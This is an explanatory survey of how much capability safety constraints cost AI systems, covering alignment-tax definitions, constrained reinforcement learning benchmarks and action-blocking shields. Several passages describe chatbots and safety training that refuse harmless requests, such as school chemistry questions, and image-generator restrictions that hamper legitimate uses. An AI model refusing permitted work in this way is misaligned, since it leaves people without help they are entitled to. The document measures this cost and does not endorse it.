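# How much capability safety constraints cost in practice

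## What counts as capability lost to a safety constraint?

A safety constraint is a rule, a training objective or an added component that rules out some of an AI system's behaviour because it might do harm. For example, a warehouse robot may have to slow down near people, and a chatbot may have to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. Such constraints often make a system less useful. The robot moves fewer boxes in a day, and the chatbot may turn away a chemistry student whose question was harmless. Researchers have tried to measure these losses in robots, simulated agents and language models, but they do not all define them the same way.

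Many of the measurements come from reinforcement learning, which trains an agent (a program that chooses actions) by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible. Training ignores anything the reward leaves out, so rewarding only speed does not teach the agent to avoid knocking people over. A designer can therefore add a constraint, such as a limit on collisions per run or a separate component that blocks unsafe actions.

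Other measurements concern language models, the systems behind chatbots. A developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. A pretrained model can continue a text but is a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further on examples of good answers, asks people to compare pairs of its answers, and uses reinforcement learning to make it produce more of the kind they prefer. Safety training is the part of this later work that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid harmful answers. Some developers also add filters that screen the finished model's inputs and outputs.

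### The term "alignment tax"

What developers give up to make an AI system safe is usually called the "alignment tax", though the idea is a little older than the name. In a set of slides titled *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) described a "benchmark AI" built from whatever ingredients work best. The goal was to produce an "aligned analog", a system that does what people want and is nearly as efficient as the benchmark. If researchers cannot produce one, Christiano warned, developers will have an incentive to skimp on alignment, and unaligned systems will gain influence. In an earlier essay on Arbital, also titled *Scalable AI control*, he suggested how large a tax would be tolerable, writing that a technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy "would seem great".

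Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, measured the loss in time. His 2017 page *Aligning adds time* compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power, one careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of success and the other taking every possible shortcut. He proposed that the careful project would take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He supported this mostly by analogy. NASA has written almost bug-free code at a hundred times the usual cost per line, and surgeons take longer to operate on a patient than they would on a plant whose death didn't matter. These analogies are reasonable grounds for expecting some delay, but they provide little basis for estimating its size in AI.

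The earliest use of the phrase "alignment tax" in Wiktionary's entry for it comes from a 2019 talk by Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented under Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019) that the tax applied only to getting a system to try to do the right thing, not to making it competent.

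Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested for an alignment tax in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) by comparing each language model's scores with and without a prompt that set it up as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The larger models lost little. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI defined the tax as "an additional cost for aligning the model". Much like Christiano, they were concerned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax.

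By this time "tax" could mean lost performance, extra expense or delay. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, had already separated performance, cost and date when comparing safe systems with their rivals. Jan Leike, who had worked on the OpenAI models, divided the tax in a similar way in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). His performance tax is the amount by which an aligned model scores lower than an unaligned one on some capability. His development tax covers researchers' time, computation and payments to the people who give feedback. For InstructGPT, the assistant OpenAI built from GPT-3, he guessed that this tax was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. The time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one fit for release, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and about three by the end of 2022.

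Which of these matters most depends on what the AI system is used for. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive for a company selling access to a language model, because its customers can easily switch to a competitor. An AI system that does alignment research has no such customers. Suppose the research needed for each new model would cost 1% of that model's development budget without a tax. A 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, which a developer could still afford. Delay would be a much bigger problem in that case, because if safety work falls behind the capabilities of new models, developers must either slow down or go ahead without it.

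Of the senses of lost capability, experiments can measure lost performance most directly, by testing two systems side by side. For language models, researchers often call this loss the "safety tax" when safety training is the cause. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as the general performance that a model will "inevitably sacrifice" when a developer fine-tunes it on safety data. The word "inevitably" does not belong in the definition, because tests have to establish whether there is a loss, and some find a gain.

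### The matched baseline

To measure a loss one needs something to compare with. The right comparison is the matched baseline: the same system, trained and tested in the same way, without the constraint. If the baseline scores B and the constrained system scores C, then

loss in points = B − C

loss as a share of the baseline = (B − C) / B

Where a lower number is better, as with the time a task takes, the subtraction runs the other way.

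The two formulas can make the same result look very different. In an experiment from *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), a setting controls how strongly a model follows a reward for being helpful, honest and harmless. The open model Qwen2.5-7B solved 82.22% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, with the setting at 0 and 65.50% with it at 2.0. It lost 16.72 points, or about 20% of its baseline. Measured by mistakes instead, its error rate nearly doubled, from 17.78% to 34.50%. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, lost only 2.27 points on the same test, or about 4% of its baseline. The paper's summary that reasoning "decreases slightly" describes Llama's result much better than Qwen's.

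Qwen's score also rose on one test, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common falsehoods as answers. It went from 56.37 to 61.05, so by the formula the loss is −4.68 points. Leike calls this a negative performance tax, and *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) discusses whether alignment work might improve performance more generally. The gain here is not very surprising, because the reward encouraged honesty, among other things.

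It is hard to find a baseline that matches the safety-constrained model in everything but the constraint. Leike's definition compares the aligned model with an "unaligned baseline", which in practice is usually the pretrained model. Against that baseline, alignment training can appear to make a model more capable. For example, people on average preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But InstructGPT was trained to follow instructions as well as to avoid harm, and the instruction training probably explains most of the preference. To isolate the effect of safety training, the baseline needs the same instruction training without the safety part. A poorly tuned baseline can also distort the measured loss.

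Studies also differ in the units they use to measure lost capability. Studies of learning agents measure reward, and tests of language models mostly count correct answers. Roboticists tend to measure how long a task takes. A common measure for chatbots and their filters is the share of legitimate requests the system refuses.

Adding these measures together does not give a meaningful total. The designer chooses the units of reward, and the zero point is often arbitrary. An agent whose reward falls from 10 to 8 has lost 20%, but if the designer adds 100 to every score, the same behaviour gives a fall from 110 to 108, which is less than 2%. A change in accuracy depends on how hard the questions were, and a refusal rate depends on which requests the testers picked. The measures can also overlap. When a model refuses a harmless question in a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), the refusal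 lowers its accuracy and raises its refusal rate, so a sum would count it twice.

Adding different kinds of loss together requires an exchange rate, which is partly a judgement about what matters. A reader of the blog post *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* (2022) argued that deaths per year is a bad measure for cars on its own, because cars that moved a millimetre per decade would score very well. The reader suggested counting everything as time per kilometre and treating the death of someone with 50 years left to live as 50 years lost. This produces a single number, but plenty of people would reject the exchange rate.

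Leike proposed computation as the common unit for measuring the tax on AI models. If an aligned model needs T% more computation at inference to match its score before alignment, the tax is T%. A model that has to write two answers every time and keep the better one has a 100% tax. Leike's other example is a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, which he puts at 40%. That is right if the model discards its first attempt and writes four new ones. If the first attempt counts as one of the four, the tax is 30%. The method doesn't work when the model refuses a request every time, because more attempts will not help.

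### Necessary cost, margin cost and method cost

A measured loss does not show by itself whether anyone could have avoided it. For that it helps to break the total into parts. Let U be the best performance possible without the constraint, K the best possible while obeying it, M the best possible under the stricter version that engineers adopt to allow for uncertainty, and A what the actual system achieves. Then

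necessary cost = U − K

margin cost = K − M

method cost = M − A

and the three add up to U − A, the whole loss.

A hypothetical hospital delivery robot makes 100 deliveries a day with no limits on its movement, the most any robot of its kind could make. The hospital then requires it to stay at least a metre away from people.

| Situation | Deliveries a day | Lost at this step | Kind of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
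| No limits | 100 | – | – |
| One-metre rule, perfect sensors, best possible driving | 95 | 5 | necessary |
| Extra distance to allow for sensor error, best possible driving | 88 | 7 | margin |
| Extra distance, actual controller | 80 | 8 | method |

Five deliveries are lost because some corridors are too narrow for the robot to pass a person at a metre's distance, so it has to wait or take another route. No change to the robot will recover these while the rule and the corridors stay the same. Seven more are lost because the sensors can misjudge distance, so the engineers make the robot keep more than a metre away. The extra distance usually protects nobody, but the robot cannot tell when it does. A constraint is conservative when it rules out probably harmless behaviour for this reason. Better sensors would recover some of the seven. The last eight are lost because the controller brakes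 too early and picks poor detours. Better software could recover them without changing the rule or the sensors.

A report that safety reduced deliveries by 20% would be correct, but the hospital would learn little from it, because only a quarter of that loss comes from the rule itself.

The same distinction helps with the extreme cases. The Alignment Forum's wiki page *Alignment Tax* describes a best case, "No Tax", where a system loses no performance by being aligned, and a worst case, "Max Tax", where it loses all of it. If a total loss is necessary cost, the task cannot be done safely at all, but if it is method cost, nobody has yet found a good way to do the task safely.

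In real experiments, the parts are hard to separate. A computer can sometimes calculate U and K exactly in a small simulated world, but nobody knows the best possible performance of a language model that never helps a poisoner. A matched baseline is also a real system with its own faults. If the hospital's unconstrained controller had managed only 96 deliveries, the experiment would have shown a loss of 16, although the constrained robot still fell 20 short of the best possible. And if a constraint happened to steer training away from a bad habit, the constrained system could beat its baseline even though the constraint lowered the best possible performance.

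### Intended losses and side effects

Safety constraints are meant to remove some abilities. Askell and colleagues counted refusing to help with dangerous acts as part of what makes an assistant harmless, so a model that stops giving instructions for a bomb has lost an ability but met its specification. Only the loss of harmless abilities, which is a side effect of the constraint, counts as wasted capability.

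Measuring the capability lost to a safety constraint requires checking which questions the model stopped answering, because a single score can hide whether the losses were intended. For example, a model might answer 90 of 100 chemistry questions correctly before safety training and 75 afterwards. If 12 of the 15 lost answers were recipes for poisons, only the other three are a side effect. If all 15 were school chemistry, the training has damaged the model's useful abilities and may not have made anyone safer.

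OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with more cautious safety measures than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. These measures made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, which Leike counts as a performance tax. The competitors were more widely adopted, but Leike notes that the products differed in several other ways, so their wider adoption is weak evidence that caution drove users away.

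The two kinds of loss are not always easy to separate. Much of the chemistry that explains how a pesticide works also explains how a nerve agent does. Persuasive writing and manipulation both require an understanding of what the reader believes and fears. A constraint that removes a shared skill like these removes both its harmful and harmless uses. One that classifies each request by its purpose may preserve more of the harmless uses, but it will misclassify some requests.

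### A geometric definition of the tax

In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) tries to define the alignment tax mathematically, using chemistry and persuasion as the main examples. At each stage of its calculation, a language model holds a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, which one can think of as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Young assumes that safety and each capability correspond to straight directions in this space, so moving the point one way makes the model safer and moving it another way makes it better at arithmetic. The whole theory depends on this assumption, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis.

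Safety training moves the point. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from the original, so Young limits how far the point can move. The effect on capability then depends on the angle between the safety direction and the capability direction. If they are at right angles, training can move the model towards safety without changing the capability. The closer the two directions are to lying on one line, the less training can change one without changing the other.

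Young defines the tax rate for a single capability as the squared cosine of this angle. The rate is 0 at 90 degrees, 0.25 at 60 degrees, and 1 at 0 degrees. For several capabilities, safety can be drawn as an arrow of length one and the capabilities as directions spanning a flat surface. The rate is then the squared length of the arrow's shadow on that surface. The share of the maximum safety gain available with no change in capability is the square root of one minus the rate. At 60 degrees, where the rate is 0.25, this share is still about 87%.

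This number is a problematic measure of lost capability because squaring the cosine removes its sign. By Young's own equations, when the angle is zero, a step towards safety raises the capability by the same amount, although Young describes this as the case where every gain in safety reduces capability. The capability falls when the angle between the two directions is more than 90 degrees. The rate is better understood as a measure of how tightly safety and a capability are tied together, and the sign of the cosine is also needed to tell whether the capability will rise or fall.

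Young also divides the rate into a permanent part and an accidental part. The permanent part comes from the subject matter, as when knowledge of chemistry serves both medicine and poisoning, and no change to the model removes it. The accidental part arises because a model has to represent more concepts than its space has dimensions, so unrelated concepts overlap slightly. Young expects persuasive writing and chemistry to overlap permanently with safety, and arithmetic and translation to overlap with it only accidentally. The permanent part resembles necessary cost. The accidental part depends on the size of the model, whereas method cost depends on how well the developers train it, so the two divisions do not match exactly.

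Besides assuming straight directions, the theory assumes that training makes only small changes, and it describes the model's average behaviour, not its response to someone trying to trick it. It also takes the safety direction as given, so it would assign a low tax to a direction that had little to do with real safety. Young reports no experiments. The theory fits several earlier findings, but Young does not count these as evidence because other models of the trade-off would fit them equally well. As a test, Young proposes measuring the angles before safety training, predicting which abilities will suffer most, then training the model and comparing the predicted order with the actual one.

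## How much reward do learning agents give up to stay within a cost budget?

Reinforcement learning is one of the easier places to measure how much performance is lost to safety constraints, because an agent's performance is already a number, its reward. Researchers add a second number, the cost, which counts unsafe behaviour. A simulated robot might collect a point of cost for each moment it spends in a danger zone. The designer sets a cost budget, which is the most cost the agent may collect in an episode (one full run of the task), and trains the agent to earn as much reward as it can within that budget. The performance lost to safety is the reward the agent gives up to stay within the budget.

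The formal version of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward for each action. The constrained kind adds a cost for each action and a budget d. If π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, then the problem is to

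maximise J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

subject to J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over many episodes, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later steps count for a little less.

The budget limits only the average cost per episode. Ignoring the discount factor γ, an agent with a budget of 25 could incur no cost in nine episodes and 250 in the tenth, and still meet the budget exactly. That may be acceptable for a robot that sometimes scuffs a wall, but it is poor protection against rare disasters, which is one reason other researchers block unsafe actions individually.

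### Training an agent to keep to a budget

The Lagrangian method, the usual way to train such an agent, turns the budget into a penalty. The agent tries to maximise

J(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

where λ is a penalty weight that never goes below zero. Training proceeds in rounds. The agent runs a batch of episodes, and an ordinary learning algorithm adjusts its policy to do better on reward minus λ times cost. Then the weight changes:

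new λ = max(0, λ + η (measured cost − d))

The step size η is a small number. The weight rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose the budget is 25, η is 0.01, the weight starts at 0, and the agent's cost over the first four rounds is 125, 85, 45 and 25. The weight rises to 1.0, then 1.6, then 1.8, and stays there in the fourth round because the agent is exactly on budget. But the policy has not finished adjusting to the higher weight, so the cost keeps falling, say to 5. If a weight of 1.2 would have been enough, the weight takes three more rounds at a cost of 5 to fall that far. During those rounds, the agent is more cautious than the budget requires.

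The weight also comes down more slowly than it goes up. Cost can exceed a budget of 25 by any amount, but it can fall at most 25 below it. One round at a cost of 125 therefore raises the weight by as much as four rounds at zero cost can lower it. Meanwhile, an agent that has learned to keep still may no longer come across the rewards that would teach it to move again.

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) mapped an agent's movements as it went through a cautious phase of this kind. The benchmark uses the engine of the video game Doom, and the agent works from the images on the screen. In a task called Remedy Rush, it collects health items and avoids harmful ones. The agent first wandered at random, then rushed around collecting everything, then hardly moved, and finally settled on a policy that earned a high reward within the budget. It used a variant of the Lagrangian method that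 sets the penalty weight from the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and the speed at which the cost is changing, which dampens the overshoot. On another task, Collateral Damage, this better control of the penalty weight raised the reward without loosening the constraint. The variant earned 43.27 at a cost of 5.03, while the plain Lagrangian method earned 29.09 at a cost of 5.61.

Constrained policy optimization, which Joshua Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017, has no penalty weight. In the form that Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, give, each update from an old policy π_k to a new policy π solves a small problem of its own:

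maximise E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to D_KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ and J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

The advantage A(s, a) is how much more reward action a brings in state s than the old policy's average choice, and A_C is the same quantity for cost. The first condition limits D_KL, which measures how much the two policies differ, because the estimates are only reliable when the new policy is close to the old one. The second requires the old policy's cost plus the predicted change to fit the budget. Dividing by 1 − γ turns an average change per step into a change over the whole episode. The method has no accumulated penalty that could overshoot. It can still break the budget because it predicts the change in cost from a limited sample of episodes and simplifies the equations to solve them quickly.

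### Keeping the reward by ignoring the constraint

Most benchmarks in this field are based on Safety Gym, which Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei of OpenAI introduced in 2019. Its simulated robots drive to goals, press buttons or push objects in arenas full of hazards. Safety-Gymnasium, by Jiaming Ji and colleagues (2023), added more tasks and robots. GUARD, by Zhao and colleagues, also builds on Safety Gym. They gave every method the same underlying learning algorithm, network size and training procedure, so their unconstrained agent is a good matched baseline. They set the cost budget at zero.

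The results below are for a task in which a robot moves to a series of goals among eight hazards. Each cell gives reward, then cost.

| Robot | Unconstrained | Lagrangian method | Constrained policy optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point (a simple moving robot) | 26.2 / 7.5 | 25.5 / 2.5 | 25.9 / 3.2 |
| Walker (two legs) | 56.7 / 9.8 | 33.8 / 3.4 | 51.9 / 8.0 |
| Arm with three joints | 19.9 / 23.9 | 6.1 / 2.1 | 16.3 / 22.1 |

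On the simplest robot, both methods removed more than half of the cost and lost at most 3% of the reward. On the arm, the Lagrangian method removed 91% of the cost but lost 70% of the reward, whereas constrained policy optimization lost 18% of the reward but removed only 7% of the cost. Zhao and colleagues point out that in Safety Gym's experiments, too, Lagrangian methods gave up reward and constrained policy optimization gave up safety.

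None of these agents reached the budget of zero, so the table doesn't show how much reward an agent would lose by obeying the constraint. An agent may keep most of its reward because it ignores the constraint. The averages across tasks are also limited. Zhao and colleagues divide each agent's reward by the unconstrained agent's and cap the result at 1, so an agent that earns more than the unconstrained agent is counted as only matching it.

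### The share of reward that agents keep

Looking only at agents that met their budget is more informative. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained an unconstrained agent with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and seven kinds of cost-aware agent on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each agent was trained for 500 million steps, repeated ten times from different random starting points, and the cost budget was 25 per episode. In the table, the share kept is the highest reward that any cost-aware agent earned with a cost below 25, divided by the unconstrained agent's reward.

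| Task and level | What adds cost | Unconstrained reward | Best reward within budget | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Push, 1 | entering hazards while pushing a block | 64.5 | 64.3 | almost 100% |
| Spider Lift, 1 | putting down two of six feet | 16.8 | 16.6 | 99% |
| Point Goal, 1 | entering hazards | 36.6 | 34.3 | 94% |
| Point Circle, 1 | crossing a boundary | 127.0 | 114.5 | 90% |
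| Spider Lift, 2 | putting down three of six feet | 17.0 | 13.6 | 80% |
| Reacher Reach, 3 | moving an arm through hazards | 206.2 | 125.4 | 61% |
| Point Circle, 3 | crossing a tighter boundary, entering hazards | 127.5 | 57.7 | 45% |
| Humanoid Velocity, 1 | breaking a speed limit | 5,376.4 | 2,442.8 | 45% |
| Walker Pathway, 3 | stepping on hazards | 11,024.5 | 4,302.8 | 39% |
| Humanoid Velocity, 2 | breaking a lower speed limit | 5,966.2 | 1,785.6 | 30% |
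| Spider Lift, 3 | putting down four of six feet | 15.6 | 0.1 | under 1% |

These shares are rough. Even with ten repeats, the uncertainty is about 5% of the score on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest, so the difference between 99% and 94% means little. The reward on the Spider Lift and Walker Pathway tasks also includes a bonus for staying upright, which counts towards the share even if the robot makes no progress on the task.

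The table also picks the best method for each task after the fact, so someone who had to choose a method in advance would usually do worse than it shows. The Lagrangian method was the only one to meet the budget on every task at levels 2 and 3, but it earned the best reward within the budget on only two of the 24 combinations of task and level. On Point Push at level 1, it kept 41% of the unconstrained reward, while the best method, FOCOPS, kept nearly all of it.

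### What makes a task expensive

Agents give up little reward for safety when a safe route leads to the same reward. In Point Goal, the unconstrained agent drove straight through the hazards between its goals and reached 33 goals in an episode. One of the constrained agents that Tomilin and colleagues examined went around most of the hazards and still reached 31.

In many of the tasks where agents give up a lot of reward, the behaviour that earns the reward also adds cost. Humanoid Velocity rewards a robot for moving forward and adds cost when it goes too fast. In Point Circle, the robot earns most by circling at a set distance from the centre, but at level 3 that circle lies outside the boundary, so the robot has to follow a tighter loop that earns less. Some of the reward lost on these tasks is probably unavoidable.

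The HASARD task Collateral Damage has a similar conflict. The agent fires rockets at moving enemies while neutral characters wander nearby. The blast can kill a bystander even when the rocket hits its target, so a careful agent has to pass up many shots. The better Lagrangian variant kept 55% of the unconstrained reward there, compared with 75% on Remedy Rush, where the harmful items are separate objects that the agent can walk around.

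On other tasks, agents give up a lot of reward because the safe route is hard to learn. Tomilin and colleagues designed every HASARD task so that an agent can always avoid cost. In Precipice Plunge, the agent earns reward for descending into a cave and incurs cost when a fall hurts it. Level 1 has a staircase, and the best agent within the budget earned 237.72, or 98% of what the unconstrained agent got by jumping. Level 3 replaces the staircase with pillars of random height that move up and down, and the best agent within the budget earned 54.02, or 11% of the unconstrained agent's 487.17.

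Spider Lift at level 3 probably belongs with these tasks. The robot has to learn to walk with four of its six feet in the air. All five kinds of agent that kept within the budget used less than 2 of the 25 units of cost allowed, and none earned a reward above 0.1. They had hardly learned to do anything, not even a slower but safer walk, and it is unclear how well the best possible policy would do.

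### How much better training recovers

On Walker Pathway at level 2, the unconstrained agent happened to stay within the budget, with a cost of 21.8 and a reward of 10,433.8. The best cost-aware agent earned only 7,460.7, or 28% less. Because the unconstrained agent's policy already met the budget, this is an unusually clear example of reward lost because of the training method rather than the constraint itself.

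The result for Humanoid Velocity at level 3 is less clear. The best agent within the budget earned a reward of 902.5 with a cost of only 4.2, against a budget of 25. Another agent went over the budget, with a cost of 36.3, and earned 2,845.7, more than the unconstrained agent's 2,583.0. The agents within the budget were probably far from the best policy it allowed, since the 11 units of cost over the budget are unlikely to explain a difference of about 1,900 points of reward.

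Some of the lost reward has little to do with safety. PPO has a setting, the clip, that limits how far the policy can change in one update. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, the Lagrangian agent's reward on Point Push at level 1 rose from 25.3 to 81.2, while its cost stayed just under 25. The unconstrained agent had earned 64.5 at the old setting, but the new one would probably have helped it as well, so the result doesn't show that the constraint made the agent more capable. The same caution applies to Point Goal at level 2, where FOCOPS earned 73.3 within the budget and the unconstrained agent earned only 30.0. Adding a constraint cannot raise the best possible reward, so the unconstrained agent must have been far below the best it could have earned.

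The order of training also affects how much reward an agent earns. On the hardest level of Remedy Rush, Tomilin and colleagues compared an agent trained only on that level with one that split the same number of steps across all three levels, starting with the easiest. The agent trained only on the hardest level earned a reward of 6.65, while the other earned 18.82 at a similar cost. An agent that starts on the hardest level tends to learn that moving around is dangerous before it learns that doing so earns reward.

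The largest recovery of lost reward came from changing what the agent had to learn. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) studies the Push tasks of Safety Gym, where a robot must push a box to a goal without hitting obstacles. The learning agent only chooses where the robot should go next, and a separate planner finds a path there that avoids the obstacles. On two difficult versions of the task, this system succeeded more than half the time, about 20 times as often as the strongest earlier methods with similar safety. Much of the earlier loss therefore came from the methods rather than from the safety constraint itself. However, the planner had the advantage of receiving the obstacles' approximate positions, and the obstacles never moved. Yang and colleagues also set the budget at zero instead of the usual 25, which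 hurt the Lagrangian methods they compared it with.

### The price of a unit of safety

Tomilin and colleagues tested how much reward agents give up for each unit of cost they avoid, using an agent that has no budget but loses a fixed amount of reward for each unit of cost. They tried four penalty sizes on the first level of every HASARD task. Each cell below gives reward before the penalty, then cost. The rewards are higher than in their main experiments, so they are comparable only with each other.

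| Points lost per unit of cost | Collateral Damage | Remedy Rush | Precipice Plunge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 109.6 / 41.3 | 94.9 / 50.5 | 609.7 / 408.4 |
| 0.5 | 86.7 / 33.2 | 57.0 / 23.1 | 441.6 / 399.1 |
| 1.0 | 64.8 / 24.6 | 18.3 / 6.0 | 196.9 / 2.3 |
| 2.0 | 30.4 / 8.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 203.5 / 1.2 |

The paper concludes that less cost always means less reward, but the amount of reward lost per unit of cost avoided varies a great deal. In Remedy Rush, going from the smallest penalty to the next avoided 27 units of cost and lost about 1.4 points of reward per unit. Avoiding the last 6 units lost about 3 points per unit, and by then the agent had stopped collecting anything. In Precipice Plunge, the agent abruptly stopped jumping somewhere between a penalty of 0.5 and 1.0, which removed almost all of the cost and more than half of the reward. Doubling the penalty after that lowered the cost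 a little further and left the reward slightly higher. A fixed penalty is also a clumsy way to meet a budget, since nobody can tell in advance which penalty will produce a given cost.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, reduce the trade-off to a single number. Their method, SafeQIL, is for cases where nobody can write the constraint down. The agent has no budget and never sees the cost. It learns what is safe from 40 episodes in which a person controlled the robot from a keyboard. To compare SafeQIL with other methods of this kind, they calculate

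ratio = percentage fall in cost / percentage fall in reward

with both falls measured from an unconstrained agent. On a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, SafeQIL lowered the cost by 30.4% and the reward by 80.8%, a ratio of 0.38. On a circling task it lowered them by 92.5% and 54.0%, a ratio of 1.71.

The ratio doesn't show how dangerous the agent still is or how much it can still do. On the circling task, two versions of an older method both scored 1.06, but one had a reward of 28.4 and a cost of 178, while the other had a reward of 8.2 and a cost of 34. Hardly anyone choosing a robot would consider them equally good. The ratio is also hard to interpret at the extremes. If an agent becomes safer and earns more reward, the fall in reward is negative, so the best possible outcome gets a negative score. If the unconstrained agent earns very little, small differences become huge percentages.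 On a task that involves pushing an object, the unconstrained agent's reward was only 1.50, so an agent with a reward of −9.05 had a "fall" of 703%.

The people at the keyboard are a more useful comparison. They incurred no cost on any of the four tasks that Papadopoulos and Vouros used. On the navigation task they earned 11.39, while SafeQIL earned 5.27 with a cost of 34. On the pushing task they earned 7.46, about five times as much as the unconstrained agent. The best safe policy must earn at least as much as these people did, so on both tasks much of the trained agents' shortfall came from a lack of skill rather than from the constraint.

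## What does it cost to block unsafe actions one by one?

A shield is stricter than a constraint that limits unsafe behaviour only on average. It checks each action before the agent takes it, and blocks any that could lead to a breach of a safety rule. The agent loses reward when the shield blocks high-reward actions that are unsafe, or blocks harmless ones by mistake. Even so, shielded agents have learned faster or earned more reward than unshielded ones in several experiments.

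### How to build a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought shields into reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. In one of their examples, the agent opens and closes the inlet valve of a hot-water tank and tries to keep the heater's energy use low.

The shield is built from a model of the environment and a safety rule. The model can be coarse. It has to include everything that could happen, but not the probabilities. For the tank, the model is that it holds 100 litres and that each second up to 1 litre flows out and, while the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. The safety rule is that the tank must never run dry or overflow, and that the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

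A program then computes the set of states from which the agent can always obey the rule. It starts with every state that satisfies the rule and removes any state in which every available action might lead outside the set. It repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The shield allows only actions that are certain to keep the system inside the remaining set.

At 95 litres, for example, the tank is not yet overflowing. But once the agent opens the valve, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Computing this shield took less than a second.

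### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways for a shield to intervene. Masking removes the unsafe actions before the agent chooses. The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in a grid world with lava, where the user's risk threshold determines how far the agent must stay from the lava. Replacement lets the agent choose any action but swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one, such as a random safe action or emergency braking. Projection changes an unsafe choice to the nearest safe action.

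A common way to do projection uses a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. Suppose a robot is driving straight towards a wall, and h is its distance from the wall in metres. The agent proposes a speed, u_agent, and the shield finds the speed u that solves

minimise (u − u_agent)²

subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constraint limits the robot's speed towards the wall in proportion to the remaining distance, h. The distance shrinks at the robot's speed, u, so dh/dt is −u and the constraint becomes u ≤ αh. If α is 0.5 per second and the robot is 2 metres from the wall, the limit is 1 metre per second. The shield reduces a proposed speed of 3 metres per second to 1 and leaves a proposed speed of 0.8 unchanged. At 1 metre from the wall, the limit is 0.5 metres per second, so the robot slows down as it approaches and never hits the wall.

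Now suppose a sloping floor might push the robot towards the wall at up to 0.3 metres per second. To be safe against the worst push, the shield has to require u ≤ 0.5h − 0.3. At 2 metres, the limit drops from 1 to 0.7 metres per second. At 0.6 metres it reaches zero, so on a level floor the robot can never use the last 60 centimetres. The lower limit is a margin cost, and it applies whether or not the floor slopes.

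### The most permissive shield

The most permissive shield blocks an action only if it could take the agent to a state from which it can't guarantee staying safe. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields interfere as little as their model allows. Every action the shield blocks could lead to a breach in at least one environment consistent with the model, whatever the agent did afterwards.

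*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a shield has no margin cost if the model is exact. The shield leaves safe actions unchanged, so the best safe policy performs equally well with or without it. No other policy can earn more reward behind the shield, because only safe actions get through. An agent that learns the best policy behind the shield therefore earns as much reward as the best safe policy.

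Oh and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between safety and performance is "not inherent", but their theorem compares the shielded agent with the best safe policy, not with the best policy overall. The necessary cost, which is the performance gap between those two policies, therefore remains. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy and that the same shield stays on after training.

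The result also depends on the rule being absolute. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a rule allows a small probability of harm, no shield can both guarantee safety and leave every safe policy alone. A simple example illustrates the proof. A coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with an action that always ends in disaster, and the rule allows disaster in at most half of all runs. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one room obeys the rule, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. When the agent is in one room, its history contains no information about what it would have done in the other. A safe shield must therefore block the action in at least one room, which rules out the policy that takes it only there, even though that policy obeys the rule. Blocking that policy lowers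 the achievable reward only if it was better than the ones that remain.

### What makes a shield expensive

A coarse model makes a shield block more actions than it needs to. If at least half a litre always flowed out of the water tank each second, the agent could safely open the valve at 94 litres. The shield blocks this because its model includes the possibility that no water flows out.

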